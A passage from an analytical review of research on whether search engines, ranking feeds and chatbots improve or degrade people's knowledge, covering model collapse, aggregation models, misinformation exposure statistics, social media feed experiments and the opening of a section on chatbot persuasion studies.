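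In practice, engineers would drop the table and look for another sign of quality, which publishers would then try to copy. The outcome depends on how hard the sign is to copy. If the engine could reward something that only reviewers who had tested the product could supply, publishers would have to start testing, and their adaptation would leave readers better informed. If publishers instead cut back on testing to pay for tables, fewer than 300 reviews would be genuine, and readers could end up worse off than without the engine.

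### Learning from text that AI has shaped

AI developers face the same problem when they train new models on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models collapse when trained repeatedly on generated data. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the effect as degeneration and a loss of diversity.

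When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare knowledge disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if each model's probability of mentioning the disease exactly matches the frequency in its training documents, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 generated documents mentions it. The chance that mentions of the disease disappear within five rounds is about 73%, and once they disappear they cannot return.

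Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers can avoid this by adding generated data to the human data instead of replacing it. The arithmetic favours them. Suppose each model estimates an average from its training data, and that the random error from one batch of data has a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the tenth model's error has a variance of 10. If every batch stays in the training set, the tenth batch has only a tenth of the weight, and the variance is

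1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

However many models follow, it never exceeds about 1.64.

This works because random errors partly cancel. If every model instead shifts its output by one unit in the same direction, the tenth model is off by 9 units when each batch replaces the last and by about 1.9 when the batches accumulate. Keeping the human data greatly slows that drift but does not stop it.

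A developer also has to know which data originated with people. Old archives are safe, but they contain nothing about recent events. Filtering out machine-written text would not be enough, because people repeat what chatbots have told them. If 60 of 100 people who review a restaurant took their opinion from the same chatbot, the 100 reviews contain at most 41 independent judgments, even though people wrote every review. A system that trains on those reviews may treat the chatbot's opinion as the view of a majority.

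### Updating speed

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the economists behind the model of depleted knowledge, study this loop between an AI and the people who use it. Their model contains no data on real systems. Everyone starts with one independent clue about some fact, and then repeatedly revises their belief in light of what their contacts and the AI tell them:

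New belief = (1 − β) × average of contacts' beliefs + β × AI output

New AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

β is how much a person relies on the AI. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. The developer chooses how much weight each group's beliefs receive in training.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group. The clues are equally good, so an ideal final belief would give the majority's clues 67% of the weight. Suppose also that two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. Minority members then get about 17% of what they hear from the majority, and majority members get about 5% from the minority. Without AI, everyone eventually shares a belief that gives the majority's clues 78% of the weight.

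If the developer weights the two groups by their size, the result depends on who relies on the AI:

| | Majority relies on AI a little (β = 0.1), minority a lot (β = 0.9) | Majority relies on AI a lot, minority a little |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 74% | 63% |
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 83% | 55% |

In both cases, the slow AI brings the final belief closer to the ideal 67% and the fast AI moves it further away. In the first case, the majority mostly ignores the fast AI and keeps its own views, which the AI learns and passes to the minority before the minority's clues have spread. In the second, the minority's views persist and spread too far. No other training weights would make the fast AI an improvement in both cases, because giving the majority more weight worsens the first result and giving it less worsens the second.

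Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the groups are sufficiently segregated, a range of training weights improves learning for every pattern of reliance and every degree of segregation they consider, provided the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold. Above that threshold, essentially no weights do. The theorem concerns weights that work across all these conditions, so a fast AI could still help in a particular society if its developer knew exactly how people were connected and how much they relied on it.

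Much of the benefit of slow updating comes from how the model begins. The AI's first output is based on people's original clues, before anyone has influenced anyone else, and a slow AI keeps that output. This is much like keeping human data in the training set. Slow updating also has no downside in the model, because the fact never changes and no new clues arrive. During an epidemic, an AI that kept its first output would soon be giving people outdated information.

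Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the threshold, so it is unclear which real systems are on the wrong side of it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, developers update leading language models only at long intervals because training is expensive, whereas social media companies can update the models behind their feeds much more often. That suggests the danger is greater for feeds, but a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim soon after it appears, without retraining.

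### One aggregator or many

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with several local ones, such as a local newspaper or a model for one profession. They now assume that the majority has clues about only one of two topics, and the minority about only the other. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. A global AI that uses the same training weights for both topics can't give each group more weight on the topic that group knows.

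The model assumes that whoever builds the local aggregators already knows which group to trust, which gives those aggregators a large advantage. The model also gives people without clues a belief of zero instead of no belief, so their ignorance counts as evidence. If the truth on each topic is 1, people in the example above would, without any aggregator, settle on 0.78 for the majority's topic and only 0.22 for the minority's.

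"Global" here means using the same training weights for every topic, not belonging to one company. A single chatbot that gave more weight to nurses on nursing and to farmers on soil would avoid this conflict. The result therefore supports weighting sources by topic more than it supports having many separate chatbots.

### A model of "epistemic collapse"

Wu and colleagues combine the loop between models and their training data with the claim that people who hand their thinking to AI become less able to think. They describe human ability H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M with three equations:

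Change in H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

Change in Q = cH − dA + r_Q

Change in M = eQ − fS + r_M

In these equations, u is people's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1. A and S represent contamination by AI-generated material, and both are proportional to u × M. The r terms represent outside help, such as education or better curation of data, and the other letters are positive constants. In simulations, all three quantities can grow together, settle at a moderate level or decline to a poor one. Wu and colleagues conclude that society shifts from growth to decline at a critical level of reliance.

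The first equation assumes that reliance reduces human ability, so H settles at (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(bu), which falls as u rises. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, H is 4 at u = 0.2, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8. Neither Q nor M appears in that equation, so at a given level of reliance people end up equally able whether the AI is excellent or useless. The model therefore can't show whether more capable AI harms human ability.

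The equations don't produce a tipping point either. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they have exactly one steady state, which is stable and changes smoothly as reliance rises. Wu and colleagues place the threshold at the level of reliance where data quality falls fastest. In the steady state, that is always the lowest level considered, so the threshold depends on where the graph begins. One of their proposed remedies also fails in the long run. Raising r_M, the outside effort to improve AI models, leaves the steady level of M unchanged and lowers data quality.

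Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and say they have not validated it quantitatively. Their predictions are more useful than their equations because researchers can test the predictions. They predict, among other things, that people who rely more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary, and that models trained on generated data will do worse on unfamiliar problems while holding steady on familiar ones. The collapse in human ability follows only from the first equation, and until someone tests these predictions, a reader who doubts that reliance weakens people has no reason to accept that equation.

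## The view that the harm is overstated and stronger systems can inform

The four accounts explain how information systems could damage people's understanding, but mostly not how often this happens. Some researchers who study what people read and believe think the damage is much smaller than public debate suggests. Others accept that the risk is serious and hope more capable AI can remedy it. These are separate claims, and they are in some tension. If little false content reaches people, tools for catching it can't help much, and people who are hard to mislead may also be hard to inform.

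### How much false content people see

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that alarming statistics about misinformation usually leave out how much other content people see. Russian trolls' posts reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but by one estimate those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around that election. Fake news sites supply about 0.1% of Americans' total media diet, including television. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

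Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

Budak and colleagues think that people who consume fringe content mostly go looking for it. Many viewers of extremist YouTube channels subscribe to them or follow links from fringe sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not discernibly fall, because its users moved to similar sites. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for someone to go to YouTube for baking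 videos and end up on Nazi websites.

This is good evidence against the idea that feeds routinely turn ordinary users into extremists. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a feed can leave people less informed without showing them anything false, and counting visits to untrustworthy websites would not detect this. Celebrity gossip can displace news, and true stories can mislead. Politicians on the far right, for example, use accurate reports of crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general.

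Demand is also hard to separate from the system's earlier influence, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, because recommendations respond to users' choices and then shape later ones. In the simulations by Krueger and Carroll and their colleagues, the recommender changed users' tastes, so a researcher who arrived afterwards would have seen a system giving people what they wanted.

### Why more false content may not find more readers

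Generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reply that more of it matters only if people want more than they can already find. The internet already offers far more false content than anyone reads, usually for free. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's experience of their institutions matters more than access.

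Better fakes may not persuade many more people. Photoshop has let people forge convincing pictures for decades, yet journalists and fact-checkers struggle more with crude edits and genuine pictures taken out of context. People who want a picture to support a story they already believe do not need it to be very good.

Reliable publishers can use AI too. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, Simon and colleagues argue, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content by 20 to 100 times as much before misleading content benefited more. That threshold seems too high. Suppose that 5 of every 100 articles people read are false, and that AI makes false articles 10% more appealing and reliable ones 1% more appealing. Demand grows by 0.5 false articles and 0.95 reliable ones, so reliable content gains more. But Simon and colleagues also argue that attention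 is finite. If people still read only 100 articles, about 5.4 are now false and 94.6 reliable, so they read fewer reliable articles than before. With fixed attention, false content takes a larger share whenever its appeal grows faster than that of reliable content. The change in this example is tiny, though, which supports their broader claim that the effects would be modest.

Simon and Altay, two of the three who wrote the 2023 essay, have since conceded part of this. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), their essay on AI and elections, assumes that cheap, high-quality content will help producers of misinformation more than reliable publishers, who have reputations to protect. They also accept that conversations with language models can change people's opinions on many topics, whereas the 2023 essay had called it unproven that personalized content would be more persuasive. They still expect little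 effect on elections, because persuaders first have to get people's attention, and that currently costs more with a chatbot than with ordinary campaign methods.

Simon and Altay left open whether models persuade better when their claims are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in three experiments, and their title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, suggests that falsehood is not much of an obstacle. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not cause the widespread damage some people feared in the 2024 election year, but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability".

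### How easily people believe what they are told

The doubters draw partly on Mercier's work on gullibility. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reasons that if humans are reasonably well adapted, they should be wary of what others tell them. He reviews experiments in which people check messages against what they already believe and trust a source according to its competence and goodwill. 80,000 Hours summarizes his later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, as arguing that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

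Simon and Altay cite evidence that fits this view. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, participants were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

If people mostly err by rejecting true claims, a more convincing system could help them even though they would accept more of its errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and users believe 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which leaves them with 63 true beliefs and 2 false ones. If a more assured style raises both rates by ten percentage points, they have 72 true beliefs and 3 false ones. Counting only the errors users accept leaves out the nine extra true beliefs. The result is much worse on subjects where the chatbot is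 right only half the time, because users then gain one false belief for every true one.

People's wariness may not work on chatbots. A listener can often tell when a person doesn't know the subject or has something to sell, but a chatbot can sound equally fluent and helpful whether it is right or wrong. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) hypothesizes that the optimization that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's defences. Mercier's argument also has little bearing on the model in which shared knowledge is depleted, because the advice in that model is good and nobody is being deceived.

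### AI as an aid to understanding

People who expect AI to help often start from the time and effort that checking takes. Nguyen, for example, did not look into his children's vitamins because he had no time. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that AI can think far more cheaply and quickly than people, and can carry knowledge out of the specialist communities where it tends to stay.

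The readers who searched for "engineered famine" found sites that used the phrase. A more capable system could trace the claim to whoever first made it, search for evidence about food supplies using neutral terms, explain that evidence to someone who knows no economics, and show where experts disagree. A more powerful system would then correct the misleading impression left by the search engine, provided it did these things accurately.

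Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes browsers that could show where a claim came from, how reliable its author has been, and any context that readers of different political views have found helpful. X already attaches such context to some posts through Community Notes. According to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), other major platforms are adopting similar systems as alternatives to top-down fact-checking.

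Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people publish. If everyone could easily see a politician's record of false statements, the politician would have a reason to make fewer. Sources would again adapt to the system, but in ways that help readers, as long as they could not fake a good record.

A related proposal, the "full epistemic stack", would keep the results of such checks in shared records. If one reader's AI assistant traced a statistic to its original survey, everyone who later came across the statistic could use that work. This kind of pooling helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Software could also write up the engineer's bug for her.

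### Who would build and pay for these tools

Forethought estimates that an AI-written note would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents for each social media post. If 10,000 people read the post, even 10 cents comes to a thousandth of a cent per reader. But flagging misleading rhetoric in everything one person reads could take 3 million tokens (fragments of text) per hour of reading, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Careful checking therefore looks affordable for a post that thousands of people see, but much less so for a chatbot reply that only one person reads.

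Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* looks to leading AI companies, major philanthropic funders and governments to back the most ambitious tools, because AI systems would do much of the development and would need a lot of computing power. It acknowledges that they may not see the work as a priority. *What's important in AI for epistemics* also predicts that whoever has the most advanced models will have a big advantage, and expresses the hope of impressing them enough that they invest.

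This assumption is the weakest part of the proposal, because a company that earns money from engagement may not want a tool that sends people away once they have understood something. Forethought would prefer builders whose incentives match the public good, but it doubts that many of them can afford the computing. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller independent groups evaluate the tools that richer organizations build. Forethought also expects most people won't seek these tools out, so it suggests building them into existing platforms and browsers, but that would leave much of the decision with companies whose incentives are part of the problem.

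The epistemic stack does not need a central owner. Several institutions similar to public libraries could maintain the records, or anyone could contribute to them. Either arrangement would reduce dependence on any one company, but the stack would then be a public good that no one in particular profits from funding. Its proponents think the greatest difficulty is probably getting people to use the stack.

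Forethought thinks AI could either improve or worsen people's understanding overall, and that early choices may have lasting effects because people with good tools are better at recognizing and building the next ones. Its list of dangers includes much of the case for harm, such as training that rewards persuasion instead of truth and the loss of people's ability to think critically. It adds that a mediocre tool that wins people's trust early may be hard to replace.

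### Earlier alarms

Scholars and critics have worried about new media before. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a confusing and harmful abundance of books. After Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* aired in 1938, newspapers reported a mass panic, which later historians think they greatly exaggerated. In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making people stupid. Simon and Altay see fears about AI as another example of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

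This history is a reason not to treat alarm itself as evidence of harm. According to the 2023 essay by Simon and colleagues, institutions also learned to accommodate photography and film, although people could always manipulate both.

This does not show that the earlier fears were mistaken. Budak and colleagues think questions about social media's total effect on society are probably unanswerable, as they are for television. If so, nobody can call the worries about television a false alarm. Some broadcasts did terrible harm. In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM incited its listeners to kill Tutsi. Even if print and web search have plainly done more good than harm, that is weak evidence about the effect of making them more powerful.

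AI also differs from earlier media. A medical handbook gives every reader the same text, so a doctor still has to work out how it applies to a patient. A chatbot can do that work for the doctor, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that work is what produces shared knowledge. Forethought adds that AI output can become training data for later models, and that AI may change people's information faster than they can adapt.

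Stafford is more hopeful in *Language models are persuasive*, arguing that people will trust models less if made-up facts corrupt them. But that safeguard depends on people discovering the errors.

### What the doubters concede, and what divides them from the critics

The doubters' evidence comes mainly from rich democracies. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms do less about it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. *Misinformed about misinformation* points out that platforms are also sharing less data, particularly in the Global South, so better evidence may be slow to arrive.

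Budak and colleagues also accept that heavy consumption among small groups can be dangerous, and that people's reliance on social media for news could change what news producers publish. In their 2023 essay, Simon and colleagues largely set aside chatbots' unintended mistakes because they saw no clear way for these to create a significant risk to society. Such mistakes are central to the worry that people do not check convincing answers, so a low level of deliberate misinformation does not remove that worry.

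Much of the remaining disagreement between critics and doubters is about facts, beginning with how ranking affects what people know. If feeds mostly show people what they want, a stronger ranking algorithm should make little difference to what most people know. But if a stronger algorithm displaces informative material, or leads publishers to produce less of it, people should know less than they would under a weaker one.

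They also disagree about whether more capable chatbots will correct more false beliefs than they create, or become convincing faster than they become accurate.

The dispute over reliance on AI is about whether people who get good answers from it keep their skills and continue to contribute knowledge that others can learn from. Figures on exposure to misinformation cannot settle this, because people could lose those skills even if every answer they received were true.

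## Do stronger ranking algorithms leave people knowing less?

Researchers can test how feeds affect what people know by randomly assigning some users to give up a feed, or to see a different version of it, and comparing them with users who carry on as before. Several teams have done this since 2018, some with tens of thousands of users. Most were more interested in political attitudes and well-being than in knowledge, and a feed can change any one of these without changing the others.

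### Giving up Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly chose Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users knew less about the news than people who kept their accounts, but they were also happier and less politically polarized. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

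The loss of knowledge makes sense given how people used the time they no longer spent on Facebook. They watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family, so Facebook had apparently not been stopping many of them from reading newspapers.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. As in earlier research, leaving Facebook lowered people's political knowledge and raised their well-being. Pooling the studies, the paper estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile.

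People can also learn more from a platform by following better sources. Altay and colleagues (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, recruited 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. For two weeks, some followed two reliable news accounts and the rest followed accounts that did not cover news. Afterward, the news followers knew more and had more accurate beliefs.

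These results count against the idea that people would be better informed with no feed at all. But they are weak evidence about ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, their groups and their news links along with the algorithm.

### Changing what the feed shows

Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known test of ranking itself during the 2020 US election. For three months, they moved a random group of consenting users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users' political knowledge did not change significantly, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. The researchers had predicted that the users would know less about the campaign and the news, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on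 the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

The chronological feed did change what people saw. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. People saw more political content, but they also spent much less time on the platforms and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. Some of these changes could have increased knowledge while others reduced it, so ranking may still affect what people learn. Some critics, including the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, had suggested going back to chronological feeds. The result weakens their case, and Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concludes that the change may not improve social media.

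Another team in the project removed most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, again for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, reports that these users saw much less political news and knew less about the news by the end. The finding is a little fragile. In Iyer's account, knowledge of the election did not detectably change, and the drop in news knowledge appears in the unweighted average across participants, whereas the main estimates weighted participants to resemble Facebook's users as a whole. The drop probably happened because reshares bring people reliable news as well as, to a somewhat lesser degree, untrustworthy news.

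Two other interventions had no measurable effect on what people knew or believed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how many posts 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and the users' belief in false claims did not change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had no detectable effect on political knowledge. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites 2016 survey data in which Facebook use had no clear relation to political misperceptions among American adults.

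The longest of these experiments also looked the most likely to improve knowledge. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One of these, Add News, inserted posts matched to each user's interests from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. None of the five alternatives had a significant effect on news knowledge, which surprised the researchers.

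This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Altay and colleagues found after only two weeks. Add News may have changed too little of what its users saw, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Add News also started later than some of the other rankings because of technical delays. Or people may simply scroll past news they did not choose to follow.

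Politics is also a small part of most feeds. Posts that linked to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. A ranking change that increased them by half would add about two posts in every hundred, and users would learn from those posts only if they read them.

Another weakness of the 2020 experiments is that Meta took part in them. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Researchers also later disputed how much Meta's changes to its platform during the study had affected the comparison. If a company temporarily suppresses unreliable sources for everyone on its default feed, an experiment will compare the chronological feed with an algorithm that shows fewer of those sources than usual, and may miss a harm that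 the ordinary algorithm causes.

A browser extension avoids some of these problems because it lets researchers re-rank a feed without the company's permission. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that this overcomes an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable. However, a platform can still change the posts it sends to the extension.

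### Effects on attitudes and enjoyment

Ranking has clearer effects on how people feel about politics than on what they know about it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users posts from the engagement-based feed and a chronological one, and asked after each post how they felt about their own political side and the other. Posts the engagement algorithm chose tended to make them feel better about their own side and worse about the other.

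That experiment measured people's reactions to single posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether attitudes shift over a longer period by using a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's X feeds for ten days. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other shrank by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 1.5 degrees across their five rankings. For comparison, the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported only limited effects on polarization in experiments where people briefly used a YouTube-like site with "filter-bubble" recommendations. Stray and colleagues consider such laboratory studies inconclusive because people may behave differently on a real platform.

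A feed that is better for society may be less pleasant to use. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The drop was largest, at 0.068, for those who received Add News. A platform that judged its feed by users' reports might therefore remove the added news.

The altered feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's algorithm had already been maximizing time on the site, outsiders who were aiming at something else should not have been able to increase it. X's algorithm was therefore either optimizing for something else or maximizing time imperfectly. Researchers usually have to guess what a platform's algorithm is optimizing and how well it does so, and any claim that these experiments are about powerful optimizers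 depends on those guesses.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two, so some participants had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off.

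Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with participants who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed.

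These are changes in opinion, and someone can change their mind about a war because they learned something true or because they were misled. The X experiment's main outcomes did not measure knowledge. But some participants recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and those recordings are the most direct support in this literature for the worry that ranking displaces informative material. News organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. Entertainment accounts wrote 42.4% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 51.6% in the algorithmic ones, and political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3%.

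People might still learn as much from the algorithmic feed as from a chronological one, perhaps because they use it for longer or because activists pass the news on. Generalizing from X would also be a mistake, because Facebook's algorithm in 2020 showed people fewer untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed would have.

### What a few weeks can miss

In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the half that switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later went back to the chronological feed. People who had used the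 algorithm for years may already have followed such accounts before the experiment began.

This makes the 2020 results harder to interpret. Guess and colleagues also switched an algorithm off for people who had been using it, and that test could find no effect even if the algorithm had a large one when those people first joined. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with and reacted more strongly to the algorithm.

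Slow effects are also hard to detect. Suppose an algorithm lowers people's news knowledge by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the loss is 0.03, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most of these experiments. If the losses add up, they reach 0.6 after five years, enough to move the median person to about the 27th percentile. But if people recover half of their accumulated loss each month by hearing the news elsewhere, the loss never exceeds 0.02. A null result at three months would be consistent with both cases, and only a longer experiment could distinguish them.

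Stray and colleagues think that six months was long enough to capture lasting effects, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. That argument is reasonable for how people use a feed, but less convincing for beliefs that build up over years. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identities take much longer.

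Besides time, another problem is that these experiments change individuals' feeds but not the rest of society. Suppose engagement ranking led publishers to cut back on careful reporting, and this lowered every user's score on a news quiz by ten points. If researchers then gave half of the users a chronological feed, both halves would still see posts from the same publishers. Both would score ten points lower than they otherwise would have, and the researchers would find no difference. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the 2020 study, which could not capture how ranking changes what people produce. The users in that study also had friends who still used the algorithm and passed on what it had shown them.

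*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed. On average, each user would retweet 1.5 fewer posts, although engagement would rise in about a third of the months studied. Users would also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. The model estimates engagement and does not estimate what people would know. It also assumes that users see only accounts they have retweeted before, which leaves out the new accounts that seem to have mattered so much on X.

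An effect that an experiment cannot detect may be good, bad or absent, so none of this is evidence of harm. On Facebook, for example, the algorithm gave untrustworthy sources less exposure than a chronological feed did, which may have discouraged people from producing such material. If so, the experiment missed a benefit, since users in both groups would have had less of it to see. Critics of feeds need separate evidence that the hidden effects are harmful, such as records of how publishers changed their work after a new ranking rule.

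### Testing strength

Even a perfect version of these experiments, run for ten years on whole countries, would not show whether a feed is in reversal. They compare an algorithm with none, or with one that has a different goal, and not with a weaker version of itself. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Here are average scores out of 100 on a news quiz for users of two imaginary platforms:

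| Strength of ranking | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 |
| Weak | 58 | 50 |
| Medium | 62 | 53 |
| Strong | 55 | 57 |

Both platforms currently use strong ranking. An experiment that switched it off would find that the algorithm adds 5 points on platform A and removes 3 on platform B. A regulator who saw only those results would worry about B, even though A is the platform in reversal. A's next upgrade may well lower scores again, while B's algorithm is improving and may soon be better than having none.

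None of the experiments described here varied how strongly an algorithm optimised a fixed goal. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one doesn't isolate strength, because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. On X it also leaves out accounts that the user doesn't follow, so switching to it changes which posts are available as well as their order. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested differ from the platforms' own mainly in their goals. The closest evidence on strength comes from simulations like that of Krueger and colleagues, in which a better predictor also changed its users more.

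A direct test would keep the algorithm's goal fixed and change only its strength. The platform would use the same stock of posts and the same weights for clicks, replies and viewing time for every user. For each place in the feed, the system would draw n posts at random and show the one with the highest predicted engagement, much as Gao and colleagues did with chatbots' answers. With n = 1, there is no ranking. The chosen post is on average at the 80th percentile of predicted engagement with n = 4, the 95th with n = 19 and the 99th with n = 99. Researchers would assign users at random to these settings and first check that engagement rises with n, since otherwise they have not made the algorithm stronger.

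After several months, every participant would take a news quiz, say how sure they were of each answer, and check an unfamiliar claim without help from the feed. Researchers should also test people who have stopped using the platform, because otherwise an algorithm that drives away the users it serves worst would look better than it is. They should not adjust the scores for time spent on the platform, because if a stronger algorithm keeps people scrolling when they might have been reading a newspaper, that is part of its effect on what they know.

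The experiment would need to be large, because the difference between two neighbouring settings is probably smaller than the difference between an algorithm and none. Each group needs roughly 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes 6,400, or about 26,000 for the four settings, which is fewer than the number of Facebook users in the political advertising study. A quiz at the start would reduce the number needed, by half if people's starting scores explained half of the variation in their final ones.

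This design would still miss changes in what publishers produce unless the platform assigned whole countries or language communities to different settings. There are few such groups, and they differ in many other ways, so the results would be much less precise.

Platforms are in the best position to run the test, because they already compare new ranking models with old ones on part of their audience before release. They would only have to add a knowledge test to an experiment that now measures engagement. Outsiders could run a limited version with a browser extension. The one that Stray and colleagues built could rearrange the 30 to 50 posts that a platform had already selected from a huge stock, so researchers could shuffle those posts to weaken the final ordering but could not undo the selection.

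## Do more capable chatbots leave people with more accurate beliefs?

Whether a chatbot leaves someone with more accurate beliefs depends on how many of its claims are true and which ones the person believes. Researchers have checked very large numbers of chatbots' claims and measured how far conversations shift people's attitudes, but they have less often tested what people believe or know afterwards. As in the feed experiments, a shift in attitude alone is not evidence that anyone is better or worse informed.

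### Training a chatbot to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is probably the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A separate model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made. In a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The study measured attitudes and the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, but did not test people's knowledge.

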